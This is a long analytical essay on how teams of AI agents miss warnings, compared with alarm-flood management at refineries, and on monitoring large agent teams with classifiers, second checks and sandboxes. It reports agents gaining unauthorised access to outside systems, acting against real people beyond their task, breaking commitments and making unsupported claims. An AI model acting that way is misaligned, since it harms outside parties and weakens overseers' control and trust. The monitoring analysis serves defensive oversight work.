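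A lead without clear priorities could make things worse. In the hardest code-merging scenario, adding one lowered Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%. Giving the agents the release manager's order of priority instead of a lead raised the score to 97%, though in only five runs. This is a reason to have a person set the priorities in advance where possible.

The shared-order scenarios are the most relevant to unread messages. In one, four colleagues had a $92 budget for dinner. One of them, who has coeliac disease, had left a note asking the team not to spend the budget on expensive certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two plain side dishes would do. His agent had to get this across before another agent placed the order.

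Across these scenarios, the agent placing the order was sent the request in 94% to 99% of completed orders, depending on the model, but had it in context when ordering in only 47% to 67%. The software held each message until the receiver was idle and then delivered it as the receiver's next turn, so a busy agent could go from filling the cart to paying without seeing the request. Teams honoured the request in 56% to 68% of cases when it was in context and in 19% to 36% when it was not.

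Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders under different rules. Outcomes vary from run to run, so some failed orders succeed on a second try with no change. The right comparison for the new rules is therefore a plain rerun.

| Rule for the rerun | Opus 5: request honoured | Sonnet 5: request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
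| No order while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on the order and sign-off by each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Blocking the order cut the share that failed again from 54.5% to 26.9% with Opus 5, and from 69.7% to 37.7% with Sonnet 5. The refusal message included the number of unread messages and an instruction to read them before trying again. The notes and sign-offs may have lowered the share a little further, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Making one agent responsible for the order had no effect, probably because that agent could also order too early.

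Written rules helped less reliably. When agents were instructed to consult everybody before ordering, success across all scenarios rose from 44% to 58% with Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% with Sonnet 5, still well below the single agent's rate. Over 90% of the harmful changes to another person's items came before any message from that person's agent.

Paliskara and colleagues did not vary the amount of traffic, so their study does not show that noise hid the requests. Agents in groups of 4 to 16 missed messages mainly because they acted too early. A noisy inbox could make this worse, but removing the noise would not fix it. The clinic results hint that messaging can hurt performance. With Opus 5, teams that could not message each other succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams that could. The teams without messaging still shared patient notes and a calendar, and the study does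 not establish why they did better.

The rule needs to change for a busy lead, because requiring an empty inbox would delay most of its actions. In the queue example, the lead has nothing waiting or in hand only 10% of the time. The software should block an irreversible action only while an important request about that action is open. It should check for such requests in the same step that starts the action, so that a stop order can't arrive between the check and the action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists 20 ways that agent teams fail, including an agent misjudging when a revocation takes effect relative to an irreversible step.

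### From acknowledgement to action

Even when the request was in context, the teams in *Worse Together* failed to honour it in about a third to almost half of cases. In the clinic, too, Opus 5 teams missed urgent patients when the facts arrived over several calls. In 57% of these misses, the agent dealing with the patient had all the facts and still did not book a visit in time. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* uses the term "undrawn conclusion" for a similar failure, in which the agent's own record contains every premise but the agent never draws the conclusion that should have stopped it.

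In the clinic, better instructions raised success from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5, above the single agent in both cases. The instructions required agents to book an urgent patient before ending the call, to act on information that came through another caller, and never to pass the patient on to an alternative such as a waiting list. They may have worked better than a general rule to consult everybody because they named a specific action.

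An agent's promise to act is also weak evidence that it will. The CooperBench website attributes 32% of the coordination failures between its pairs of coding agents to broken commitments.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly who should be responsible for a warning, which *Worse Together* does not test. A manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but it could not do both. With Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less with two other models.

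Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients, and fix the harm once they noticed it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Many agents stayed within their assigned part and treated the problem as somebody else's, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The explanation fitted less well in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation.

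Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to assign responsibility:

- **Report to the manager.** Coders had to pass any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do. This did not reliably close the gap.
- **Everyone is responsible.** Each coder had orders to fix any safety problem, wherever it came from. This did not reliably close the gap either.
- **One safety lead.** A single coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. This helped with most models.
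- **A safety lead and a written safety goal.** This was the most reliable, although in the news task it still left Opus 4.6 eight points short of a single agent.

All the models came from Anthropic, and the agents were finding problems themselves rather than receiving warnings. Still, the results suggest that requiring agents to tell the lead is not enough. Whoever is responsible for a warning also needs the power to stop the script and an explicit duty to use it.

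Software can then track a request through three states. "Received" means that the text has entered the owner's context. "Accepted" means that the owner has taken on the request and named the next action. "Done" means that the software has checked the result, for example that script 14 is on hold. Only "done" should close the request. An acceptance should lapse if the facts change, as the sign-offs in *Worse Together* did whenever somebody changed the order. If a helper edits script 14 after the owner has judged it safe, the owner has to check it again.

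### A format for important requests

A form with required fields makes a helper spell out what it needs. In the migration, a helper finds at 10:41 that script 14, due to start at 10:50, will delete customer records. Without the form, it could write, "I have some concerns about the next script, which may affect records without a backup," which is true but doesn't ask anyone to do anything.

| Field | What the helper writes |
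|---|---|
| What is asked | Hold script 14, migration 7, run 2 |
| By when | 10:50, when the script starts |
| If ignored | The script permanently deletes customer records that have no backup |
| Owner | The agent that runs the scripts |
| Evidence | The delete command in the script, and last night's backup log |

The software can reject a request with an empty field and tell the sender at once, but if the sender cannot fill in the field, the software should still deliver the incomplete warning. It can sort urgent requests by deadline, and if two conflict, the owner can compare the stated consequences. The owner can also use the evidence to check the claim, which matters because agents can state things they have no basis for. In *Worse Together*, a Claude model used as a judge found unsupported claims about people in more than half of the team runs it examined.

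### When nobody answers

An escalation rule says who takes over, and when, if the owner does not respond. The times have to come from the deadline. If the deadline is *D*, each person or agent in turn has a time *t* to respond, and the final action takes a time *a*, the first message has to go out by

*D* − (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *a*).

For the warning about script 14, the rule could work like this:

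1. **10:41.** The software sends the request to the agent that runs the scripts, with a copy to the lead. The owner has two minutes to accept.
2. **10:43.** If it has not accepted, the lead becomes the owner and has two minutes.
3. **10:45.** If the lead has not accepted, the software contacts the person on call, who has three minutes.
4. **10:48.** If script 14 is still not on hold, the software puts it on hold. Only the current owner can release it, and has to give a reason.

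The four steps need seven minutes of waiting and, say, one minute for the hold to take effect, so the first message must go out by 10:42. If the helper finds the problem at 10:46, the software should hold the script immediately and contact all three at the same time. The countdown to the last step continues even after an owner accepts the request, because the owner may then forget it.

The timers have to run outside the agents. In *Worse Together*, some of the GPT-5.6-terra agents in clinic teams without messaging returned five empty replies in a row, and the software then retired them. At least 63 urgent patients called back to a retired agent and got no answer, and none of these patients had a booking by the deadline. An outside timer could have sent their calls to another agent.

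Holding the script when nobody answers means that some false warnings will delay work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a delay, *c*, the cost of the loss, *L*, and the probability *p* that the warning is right. Holding is cheaper on average when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If a delay costs €200 and losing the records costs €100,000, holding the script saves money on average as long as more than one warning in 500 is right. For an action the team can easily undo, the loss *L* is small, and the software can let the work continue while the owner decides. An agent could abuse automatic holds to block a rival's work, so the operator should limit holds to irreversible actions and regularly review which agents' holds were unfounded.

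## How process plants deal with floods of alarms

Refineries, chemical works and power stations had trouble with floods of alarms long before agent teams did. An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. Engineers mainly respond by removing alarms that need no action, and some plants have cut their alarm rates drastically this way. There is less evidence that fewer alarms help operators in an emergency. Much of the method carries over to agents, but it relies on a fixed list of alarms and on sensors that don't change their behaviour when software filters their signals, and these conditions may not hold for agents.

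### What an alarm is for

A control-room operator supervises part of a plant from a set of screens. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and a control system adjusts valves and pumps to keep these measurements on target. Nobody can watch thousands of measurements at once, so the system sounds an alarm when one leaves its permitted range. *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model* (Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar, 2017) divides the operator's response into three steps, which are noticing the alarm, working out what is wrong and correcting it.

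The international standard IEC 62682 defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". ABB, which sells alarm systems and advice on them, adds in its 2021 presentation *Alarm Management* that normal events such as "pump stopped" should not be alarms. The operator may want to look them up but doesn't need to act on them.

Until the 1970s, operators worked at wall panels, where every alarm took up space and engineering time, so engineers had to justify each one. According to ABB, software made alarms effectively free. Installers often set alarms at 20% and 80% of an instrument's range out of habit, and plants added more after every mishap. But many alarms needed no response even before software made them easy to add. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites a 1983 study by Kragt and Bonten in which only 7% of alarms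 led the operator to act.

### The explosion at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed the power supply of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and disrupted several of its units. In one unit, a vessel's outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept feeding liquid hydrocarbons into the vessel. Once it was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure-relief system into the pipes that lead to the flare, which burns off waste gas. The flare system could not handle so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

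The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace-safety regulator, investigated the explosion. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms that lasted the five hours before it. In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds. They did not recognise in time that the vessel was filling and had no outlet. Their screens gave no proper overview of the process. A display comparing flow into and out of the vessel could have revealed the problem even while the valve's signal was wrong.

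The alarms were one of several causes. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance of equipment and instruments, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With fewer alarms, the operators might have found the closed valve sooner, but shutting the unit down would have stopped the flow even if they hadn't found it.

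Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an HSE recommendation that a plant's ultimate safety should not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm. The automatic hold on script 14 follows the same principle, since it takes effect when nobody answers a warning.

### How many alarms are too many

Plants take their benchmarks from three documents. EEMUA 191 is a guide first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The other two are standards, ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation published in 2009, and IEC 62682, which followed in 2014. EEMUA says both standards are aligned with its guide. All three documents have since had new editions. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports the fourth edition of EEMUA 191.

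The table combines ABB's comparison of EEMUA 191 and IEC 62682 with the targets in VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (2016). VanCamp worked for a control-system manufacturer and sat on the ISA-18.2 committee. The figures come from superseded editions.

| Measure, per operator | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Average rate in normal running | About one alarm in 10 minutes; up to two is manageable |
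| Peak rate after an upset | No more than 10 in 10 minutes |
| Start of a flood | More than 10 new alarms in 10 minutes |
| End of a flood | Fewer than five new alarms in 10 minutes |
| Time spent in flood | Less than 1% |
| Priorities | About 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high |
| Share from the ten most frequent alarms | 1% to 5% |
| Alarms that flicker on and off | None |

Sources differ slightly on how many alarms count as a flood. Digital Refining's *Alarm floods and plant incidents* gives the ISA figure as 10 or more, while VanCamp gives more than 10.

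An average can hide floods. In one of VanCamp's examples, the operator received 16.5 alarms an hour overall, 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 an hour the rest of the time. If *f* is the share of time in flood, then

16.5 = 100.7*f* + 7.9(1 − *f*),

which gives *f* = 0.093. The operator spent about 9% of the time in floods, nine times the target, and received more than half of all alarms then. The hourly average was still below the 18 at which VanCamp's example calls for action.

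### What the benchmarks rest on

The benchmarks began as the judgement of experienced people. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, traces much of EEMUA 191 to a survey of chemical and power plants for HSE, whose results Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) published in *Alarming performance*. The survey collected data on how alarm systems performed and on attempts to improve them, rather than testing how many alarms a person can handle. In Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010), the engineer David Strobhar says the EEMUA rates were generally consensus estimates and that ISA-18.2 reused them. The agreement between the two documents therefore doesn't independently confirm the rates.

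The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and equipment makers, paid for experiments to test the figures. In the first, more than 30 students at Louisiana State University handled alarms on a simulated pipeline. They responded equally fast at one, two, five and 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but more slowly at 20. At that rate, they did about 40% better when the screen grouped alarms by priority instead of listing them by time.

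In the second experiment, refinery operators and pipeline controllers worked for an hour at a time, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* They took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms in 10 minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30. At the higher rate, a queue formed. If each alarm occupies the operator for 26 seconds, 10 minutes of alarms take 13 minutes to handle. Operators kept up with the more important alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. Grouping alarms by priority helped these professionals less, and *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) found no statistically significant difference between the displays.

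These results suggest that the benchmarks are cautious, but the participants only had to handle alarms. *The Alarm System from the Operator's Perspective* (1999) reports that operators at the Scanraff refinery in Sweden took 3.1 actions an hour through the control system in a normal week and 52.8 an hour during upsets. They also had to talk by radio and telephone, so the limit in a real emergency is probably lower than in the experiment. The difference hardly matters at Milford Haven, because the last 275 alarms, at 19 seconds each, would have kept both operators busy for about 44 minutes.

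### When people stop responding

Operators may ignore alarms even when the rate is manageable. In September 1998, explosions at a gas plant in Australia killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing on human factors, reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms. They received 300 to 400 a day, and 8,500 in one incident.

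If one operator handled all 300 to 400 alarms on an ordinary day, that was only two or three every 10 minutes, close to the benchmark. The problem was probably that so few of them mattered. People who hear many alarms that need no action learn to ignore alarms, including the occasional real one. This is called alarm fatigue, and it can develop without a flood.

### Reviewing every alarm

Engineers start by reviewing the whole list of alarms, a process they call rationalisation. For each alarm, they record its likely cause, what happens if the operator does nothing, what the operator should do, and how much time there is to do it. They remove any alarm that the operator can't usefully respond to, though the system can still log the event.

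The time available determines where to set the alarm. Suppose a tank overflows at 95% full and its level rises by 1 percentage point a minute. An operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, three to find the cause and six to have somebody close a valve by hand. If *L* is the dangerous level, *r* the rate of rise and *t* the total response time, the alarm has to sound at or below

*s* = *L* − *rt* = 95 − 1 × 10 = 85%.

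An alarm set correctly for normal operation can come too late during an upset. If the tank fills twice as fast, an alarm at 85% leaves the operator only five minutes, so it has to sound at 75% instead.

Priority depends on the same two things, the severity of the consequence and the time left to prevent it. VanCamp warns against basing priority on a long chain of further failures, because almost any alarm can lead to a disaster if every later safeguard also fails. He also warns against using priorities to sort alarms by subject, such as environment or product quality. An operator facing several alarms at once needs priorities to show which to deal with first.

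Experienced people often disagree about which alarms are useful. Atkinson had operators work through identical simulated incidents and put each alarm into one of five categories, from "action" to "nuisance". Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement interpreted like Cohen's kappa, was 0.175 for 13 operators and 28 alarms in one incident, and 0.196 for six operators and 23 alarms in another. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions.

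The five categories came from a questionnaire that EEMUA 191 recommends for scoring alarm systems. When Bransby and Jenkinson proposed the questionnaire, they called its weights "fairly arbitrary". According to Atkinson, the guide kept the target score but dropped that caution. A review should therefore record the reason for keeping or removing each alarm, rather than rely on one operator's opinion.

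### Fixing the few alarms that cause most of the load

A full review takes a long time, but fixing a handful of alarms often brings most of the relief. VanCamp says that in many control systems, as few as ten sources out of thousands produce about 80% of all alarms. In his example, a single source produced 15%.

Suppose an operator receives 1,000 alarms a day and ten sources produce 800 of them. Fixing those ten would leave 200 a day, below the benchmark of 288. A source typically produces so many alarms because an instrument is faulty, a limit is too close to the normal value, or someone uses the alarm as a reminder. The count of alarms from each source should cover a period of ordinary running, because one large upset could otherwise fill the list with alarms that rarely sound.

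### Deadbands and delays

An alarm chatters when it keeps starting and clearing because a measurement hovers around the alarm limit. A common test is whether the alarm starts three or more times within a minute.

Suppose a tank has a high-level alarm at 80%, and a ripple on the surface disturbs the reading. The sensor reports every ten seconds, starting at 0 seconds:

79.6, 80.3, 79.8, 80.4, 79.7, 80.2, 80.5, 79.9, 80.1, 79.5, 80.6, 80.8, 81.0, 81.3.

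The level crosses 80% from below five times, at 10, 30, 50, 80 and 100 seconds, so the operator gets five alarms for one slowly filling tank. Plants commonly prevent this in three ways. A deadband is a gap between the value that starts an alarm and the value that clears it. An on-delay starts the alarm only when the reading has stayed above the limit for a set time. An off-delay clears the alarm only when the reading has stayed below the limit for a set time.

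| Setting | Alarms | First alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No deadband or delay | 5 | 10 seconds |
| Deadband of 2 points (clears below 78%) | 1 | 10 seconds |
| Off-delay of 60 seconds | 1 | 10 seconds |
| On-delay of 30 seconds | 1 | 130 seconds |

The deadband and the off-delay remove the four repeats without delaying the first alarm. The on-delay makes the operator wait two minutes longer, because every dip below 80% restarts the delay. That may be acceptable for a slow tank, but a 30-second on-delay would hide a dangerous pressure rise that lasts only 20 seconds.

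A deadband can also be too wide. If the level normally stays around 77% and the alarm clears only below 70%, the alarm stays on after the problem is over. VanCamp lists this among the causes of stale alarms, which stay on for more than 24 hours.

### Suppressing alarms that the plant's state explains

Most alarm limits are set for normal operation. When operators shut down a pump on purpose, low flow and low pressure are expected, but the system still sounds an alarm for each. State-based suppression prevents these alarms with rules such as "while this pump is off, do not sound its low-flow alarm". The same approach can change limits when a plant starts up or switches products.

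Suppressing alarms based on the plant's state is risky because the control system may be wrong about that state. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a closed valve as open. A rule that relied on this signal could have suppressed the alarms that contradicted it. Rules are safer if they combine several measurements, such as a pump's motor current and flow rate, and leave the alarms on when these disagree. Suppression should also end automatically when the state ends.

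Suppressing alarms can make a plant's alarm system look better in the figures than it is. VanCamp points out that suppression removes a stale alarm from the list without correcting the condition that caused it, and recommends reviewing the lists of suppressed and stale alarms together.

### Grouping consequences under their cause

When a pump fails, the operator may get three alarms: one for the pump, one for low flow and one for low pressure. Grouping shows "pump failed" as the main alarm and puts the other two beneath it. VanCamp's ideal is one alarm for each abnormal event, chosen to lead the operator to the right action as quickly as possible.

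The software has to identify which alarm points to the original fault. The first alarm is often a good guess, but a pressure sensor may react before the pump reports its failure. A second fault can look like a consequence of the first. If a pipe bursts just after the pump fails, the operator may blame the low pressure on the pump and miss the leak. Engineers can reduce this risk by specifying how far the pressure should fall when the pump stops and adding a separate alarm that sounds if it falls further.

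Software can also compare the first alarms of a new flood with those of earlier floods whose cause is known, using methods similar to those that match DNA sequences. If a flood begins with almost the same alarms in the same order as last year's compressor failure, the software can suggest another compressor failure as the cause. It can't recognise a cause that has never occurred before.

### Shelving an alarm for a limited time

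Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm for a set time while it isn't useful. An operator might shelve the alarm from a broken sensor until a technician replaces the sensor in the afternoon. The alarm should return automatically when the time runs out, because the operator may forget it or go off shift. IEC 62682 treats shelving as a separate function with its own requirements.

Each shelved alarm needs a reason and an owner, and the next shift needs a list of shelved alarms. If the broken sensor monitors a dangerous pressure, someone also has to check that pressure another way until the repair, because shelving the alarm removes a useless signal but does not replace the lost protection.

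### What the remedies achieved

The largest reported reductions come from companies that sell alarm redesigns. ABB reports that its redesign at a gas-processing plant in Egypt cut alarms from 400 to eight in a 10-minute period, and shutdowns from 25 to six a year. The drop in alarms is too large to be chance, but ABB does not compare the plant with a similar one, so other changes may have helped reduce shutdowns.

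Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a controlled test in which eleven operators from a Canadian ethylene plant each worked through four simulated failures of a refrigeration compressor. While isolating the plant, they had to discover that a valve shown as closed on the screen had stayed open. In half the runs, they received about 250 alarms, and in the other half, state-based alarms reduced this to about five. The test also varied whether software did most of the shutdown or the operators made about 120 moves by hand.

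With five alarms, operators reported a much lower workload, but about the same amount of gas went to the flare. The researchers counted the gas until the operator found the faulty valve, so finding it much faster should have reduced the total. Automating the shutdown lowered both workload and flaring. The article reports reductions of 35% to 70% in response time, workload and flaring from the two techniques overall, but these figures do not isolate the effect of the alarm design.

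The operators knew that a valve would fail, so they were looking for it. In a real plant, where nobody announces the second fault, a shorter list might help more. Even so, the test suggests that taking routine work off the operator can matter as much as removing alarms.

### What carries over to agent teams

Like a software alarm, an agent's message takes almost no effort to send, and many messages need no response. Each remedy for alarm floods therefore has a version for agents, though most are harder to apply.

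| In a plant | In an agent team | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Review every alarm | Review every type of message and define the response to it | An agent can write a message that fits no type |
| Fix the ten worst sources | Count messages by sender and type, and correct the most common | The busiest sender may have a real problem |
| Deadband or delay | Hold a "blocked" report for a minute and drop it if the agent recovers | A stop order must never wait |
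| Suppress by state | Hold "cannot connect" reports during a planned outage | The recorded state may be wrong |
| Group under the first cause | List follow-on failures beneath the fault that caused them | A second fault may look like a consequence |
| Shelve with an expiry time | Let the lead hide a known problem until a set time | The sender may reword the report and send it again |

The review is the hardest practice for agent teams to copy. A plant with 2,000 alarms that spends ten minutes on each needs about 330 hours, and can then reuse the result for years. An agent team has no fixed list to review, because its messages can be about anything. An operator can define types for the common messages, such as progress, completion and blocked work, and filter those. A message that fits no type should always get through, since new dangers are the least likely to fit. Atkinson's results also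 support having two people decide independently which types are useless.

Agents also react to filtering, unlike a level sensor, which sends the same reading whether or not anyone has shelved its alarm. If a filter removes 100 messages, the senders may produce 100 more by repeating their reports, marking them urgent or writing to somebody else. As with rate limits, the software should tell the sender what has happened, for example "the lead knows about this fault; report again only if it gets worse".

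A helper's silence is also less informative than a working sensor's. If the sensor raises no alarm, the measurement is within its limits, but a helper may raise no alarm because it hasn't looked. The migration team can't conclude that a script is safe just because nobody objected to it, so a helper needs to report having checked it.

The numerical benchmarks do not apply to agents, because they describe people at control panels and an agent can read ten short messages in seconds. The operator of an agent team has to find that team's own limit by testing it with planted requests. The structure of the flood definition is still useful because it includes a deadband, with a flood starting at more than 10 alarms and ending at fewer than five. If tests show that a lead copes with 60 messages in 10 minutes, the software could start holding back routine updates above 60 and release them only below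 30. With a single threshold of 60, it might switch back and forth every few minutes.

State-based suppression needs the most care. Suppose the team rehearses the migration on a copy of the customer database, where deleting records does no harm. The software suppresses warnings about deleted records while the project's status says "rehearsal". The lead then connects script 14 to the real database but forgets to change the status. A helper warns that the script will delete customer records with no backup, but the software suppresses the warning. To prevent this, the software should read the state from the database connection, let stop orders through in every state, and show the lead how many warnings it is suppressing.

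It is unclear whether agents develop anything like alarm fatigue. A model does not get tired, and an agent that starts with an empty context has no memory of yesterday's false alarms. But if the context or a stored memory contains 50 warnings that turned out to be false, the agent may reasonably give less weight to the next one. An operator can test this by planting the same real warning after 0, 10 and 50 false ones and comparing the miss rates. If the miss rate rises with the number of false warnings, removing them from the context may help, although the agent loses the evidence that a particular sender is unreliable.

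## Monitoring large agent teams without flooding the reviewers

People who supervise a large agent team can also receive more alerts than they can read. If 1,000 agents rarely do anything seriously wrong, even an accurate monitor raises hundreds of false alerts for each real one. A second automatic check can shorten the list enough for one person to read, but it also discards some real alerts. Limiting what the agents can damage shortens the list without discarding real alerts.

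### Four places to catch a harmful action

Suppose an agent in the migration is about to run script 14, which deletes customer records that have no backup. An operator can catch this at four points.

| Point of review | What happens with script 14 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check before the action | Software reads the delete command and blocks it | It has to decide at once and may see little of what led to the command |
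| Approval request | The agent asks a person for permission and waits | The person is holding up the work and may approve without reading |
| Alert | A monitor notices the command and notifies a person, while the work continues | The records may be gone before the person looks |
| Later review | A model or a person reads the trace afterwards | It can explain the loss and prevent a repeat, but not undo it |

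Reviewing a large agent team's work afterward is slow and expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how about 1,200 OpenAI agents had used an unsanctioned message board, mostly during one week in July. The agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but returned twice, partly because the transcripts they had received were incomplete. They worked there for six days in total and spent roughly $400,000 in AI model credits. To read everything themselves in eight-hour days, even splitting it evenly, each would have had to read about eight items a minute.

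*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a security test in which agents acted against real people, beyond the remit of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk tests, and one of the changes it made before resuming was to monitor tests while they run.

### Why nearly every alert is false

Suppose 1,000 agents each take 200 actions an hour, or 200,000 in total, and two of those actions are serious. A monitor catches 90% of serious actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Each hour it raises

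0.9 × 2 = 1.8 real alerts and 0.005 × 199,998 ≈ 1,000 false ones,

or about 1,002 altogether. If *π* is the share of actions that are serious, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

With these figures it is 0.18%, or one alert in 557, even though the monitor judges 99.5% of all actions correctly.

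Reading every alert at two minutes each would keep 33 people busy around the clock, and each person would see a real alert about once every 19 hours of work. Busy control-room operators took 26 seconds per alarm in the simulated tests. Even at that speed, one person would need more than seven hours to get through each hour's alerts.

Making the monitor more sensitive hardly changes this, because a monitor that caught every serious action would add only 0.2 real alerts an hour. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 110,000. More of the alerts are real when a team misbehaves often. If 200 of the 200,000 actions were serious, about 15% of the alerts would be real.

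The same error rate is much less of a problem when the result goes to an agent rather than a person. If software wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless commands, each agent gets about one mistaken refusal an hour. The software can give the reason, and the agent can usually find another way to do its job. So ordinary refusals should go back to the agent, and a person should hear only about severe refusals or about an agent that gets many of them.

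### What a second check gains and loses

Now suppose a slower model checks each alert together with the surrounding trace, and passes on 90% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones. People then receive 1.6 real alerts and 10 false ones an hour, or about 12. About one in seven is real, and one person who spends five minutes on each can just keep up.

However, people now see fewer of the serious actions. The monitor catches 90% of them and the second check keeps 90% of those, so 81% reach reviewers. Of the 48 serious actions in a day, reviewers miss about nine, compared with about five if they could read every alert from the monitor.

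These results assume that the two checks make their mistakes independently. An operator who tests the second check on randomly chosen actions may find that it wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. In use, though, it runs only on actions the monitor has already flagged. If both checks run on the same model, they may wrongly flag the same kinds of actions, such as any command containing the word "delete". The second check might then pass on 30% of the monitor's false alerts, which would give reviewers about 300 an hour.

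The pair catches more when the two checks share blind spots. If the second check would miss only actions that the monitor has already missed, the pair catches 90%. If the two miss entirely different actions, the pair catches 80%. In both cases, the second check can't catch actions that the monitor missed, because it never sees them. To catch them, it would have to read every action itself and be able to alert people directly.

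| Arrangement | Alerts an hour | Real alerts an hour | Serious actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 1,002 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Second check on the monitor's alerts | 12 | 1.6 | 81% |
| The same, passing on 30% of false alerts | 302 | 1.6 | 81% |
| Both read every action and either can alert people | 2,992 | 2.0 | 99% |

The last row also depends on independent mistakes. If both checks miss the same actions, it catches 90%, no more than the monitor alone.

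An operator should therefore measure the second check on alerts that the monitor has raised. Finding the real alerts that the check wrongly discards is harder. The 990 alerts it discards each hour contain 0.18 real ones, so a person reading 20 of them at random each hour would find a real one about every 275 hours. The operator can measure these errors much sooner by planting known serious actions, in the same way as planted requests.

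### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage review of about 481 million transcripts. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests, and Anthropic was looking for more. It first searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (1.9%) that this search flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

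People could not have done the second stage, because reviewing 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person more than 750 working years. The result also depends on Claude raising very few false alarms. A false alarm on even one in 1,000 transcripts would have left people with 9,200 to check.

Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Also, because the first stage looked for internet access, it could have missed harm done entirely inside a test environment.

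Before trusting a review that finds nothing, an operator should compare the list of agents that ran with the list of agents in the log, because the log may be incomplete. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, but its earlier search for those transcripts had missed a set. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

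OpenAI's internal monitoring has more stages. The company's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small programs that detect warning signs in a model's internal calculations), a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic.

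Each added stage can lose real alerts. If alerts had to pass four automatic stages and each stage independently kept 90% of the real ones, only about 66% of real alerts would reach a person. Severe alerts should be able to skip the later stages.

### How Anthropic monitored 1,000 agents

In the 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic relied on containment as well as monitoring. Each agent worked without internet access in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. It could reach the outside only through a gateway that passed requests to the model, the shared code and the database. Besides the classifier that checked commands and file edits before they ran, an offline monitor reviewed every action the team took. Martin explains that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

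The reviewing had to be automatic because the agents produced too much text for people to read. The 1,000 agents used about two billion output tokens, a third of the roughly six billion that dozens of agents had used for the earlier proof. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, about 3,500 people would have had to read without a break for all 28.7 hours to keep up.

Containment can shorten the list of alerts as well as limit the damage. Suppose only 2,000 of the 200,000 hourly actions in the earlier example, including both serious ones, can affect anything outside the sandboxes. If the monitor alerts people only to problems among those 2,000, it raises an average of 1.8 real alerts and ten false ones an hour. The list is as short as the one from the second check, but it includes 90% of the serious actions instead of 81%.

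This works only if the sandbox is closed. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A monitor that ignored actions inside the supposed simulation would have missed the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three incidents partly to a failure of operational security, and describes changes to containment and monitoring. Software can regularly try to reach an outside address from each sandbox and stop the run if it succeeds.

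The mathematics run was also unusually easy to review, because the agents had no customer data to lose and a grader checked their proofs. The migration team has neither advantage once it works on real records.

### When agents ask for permission

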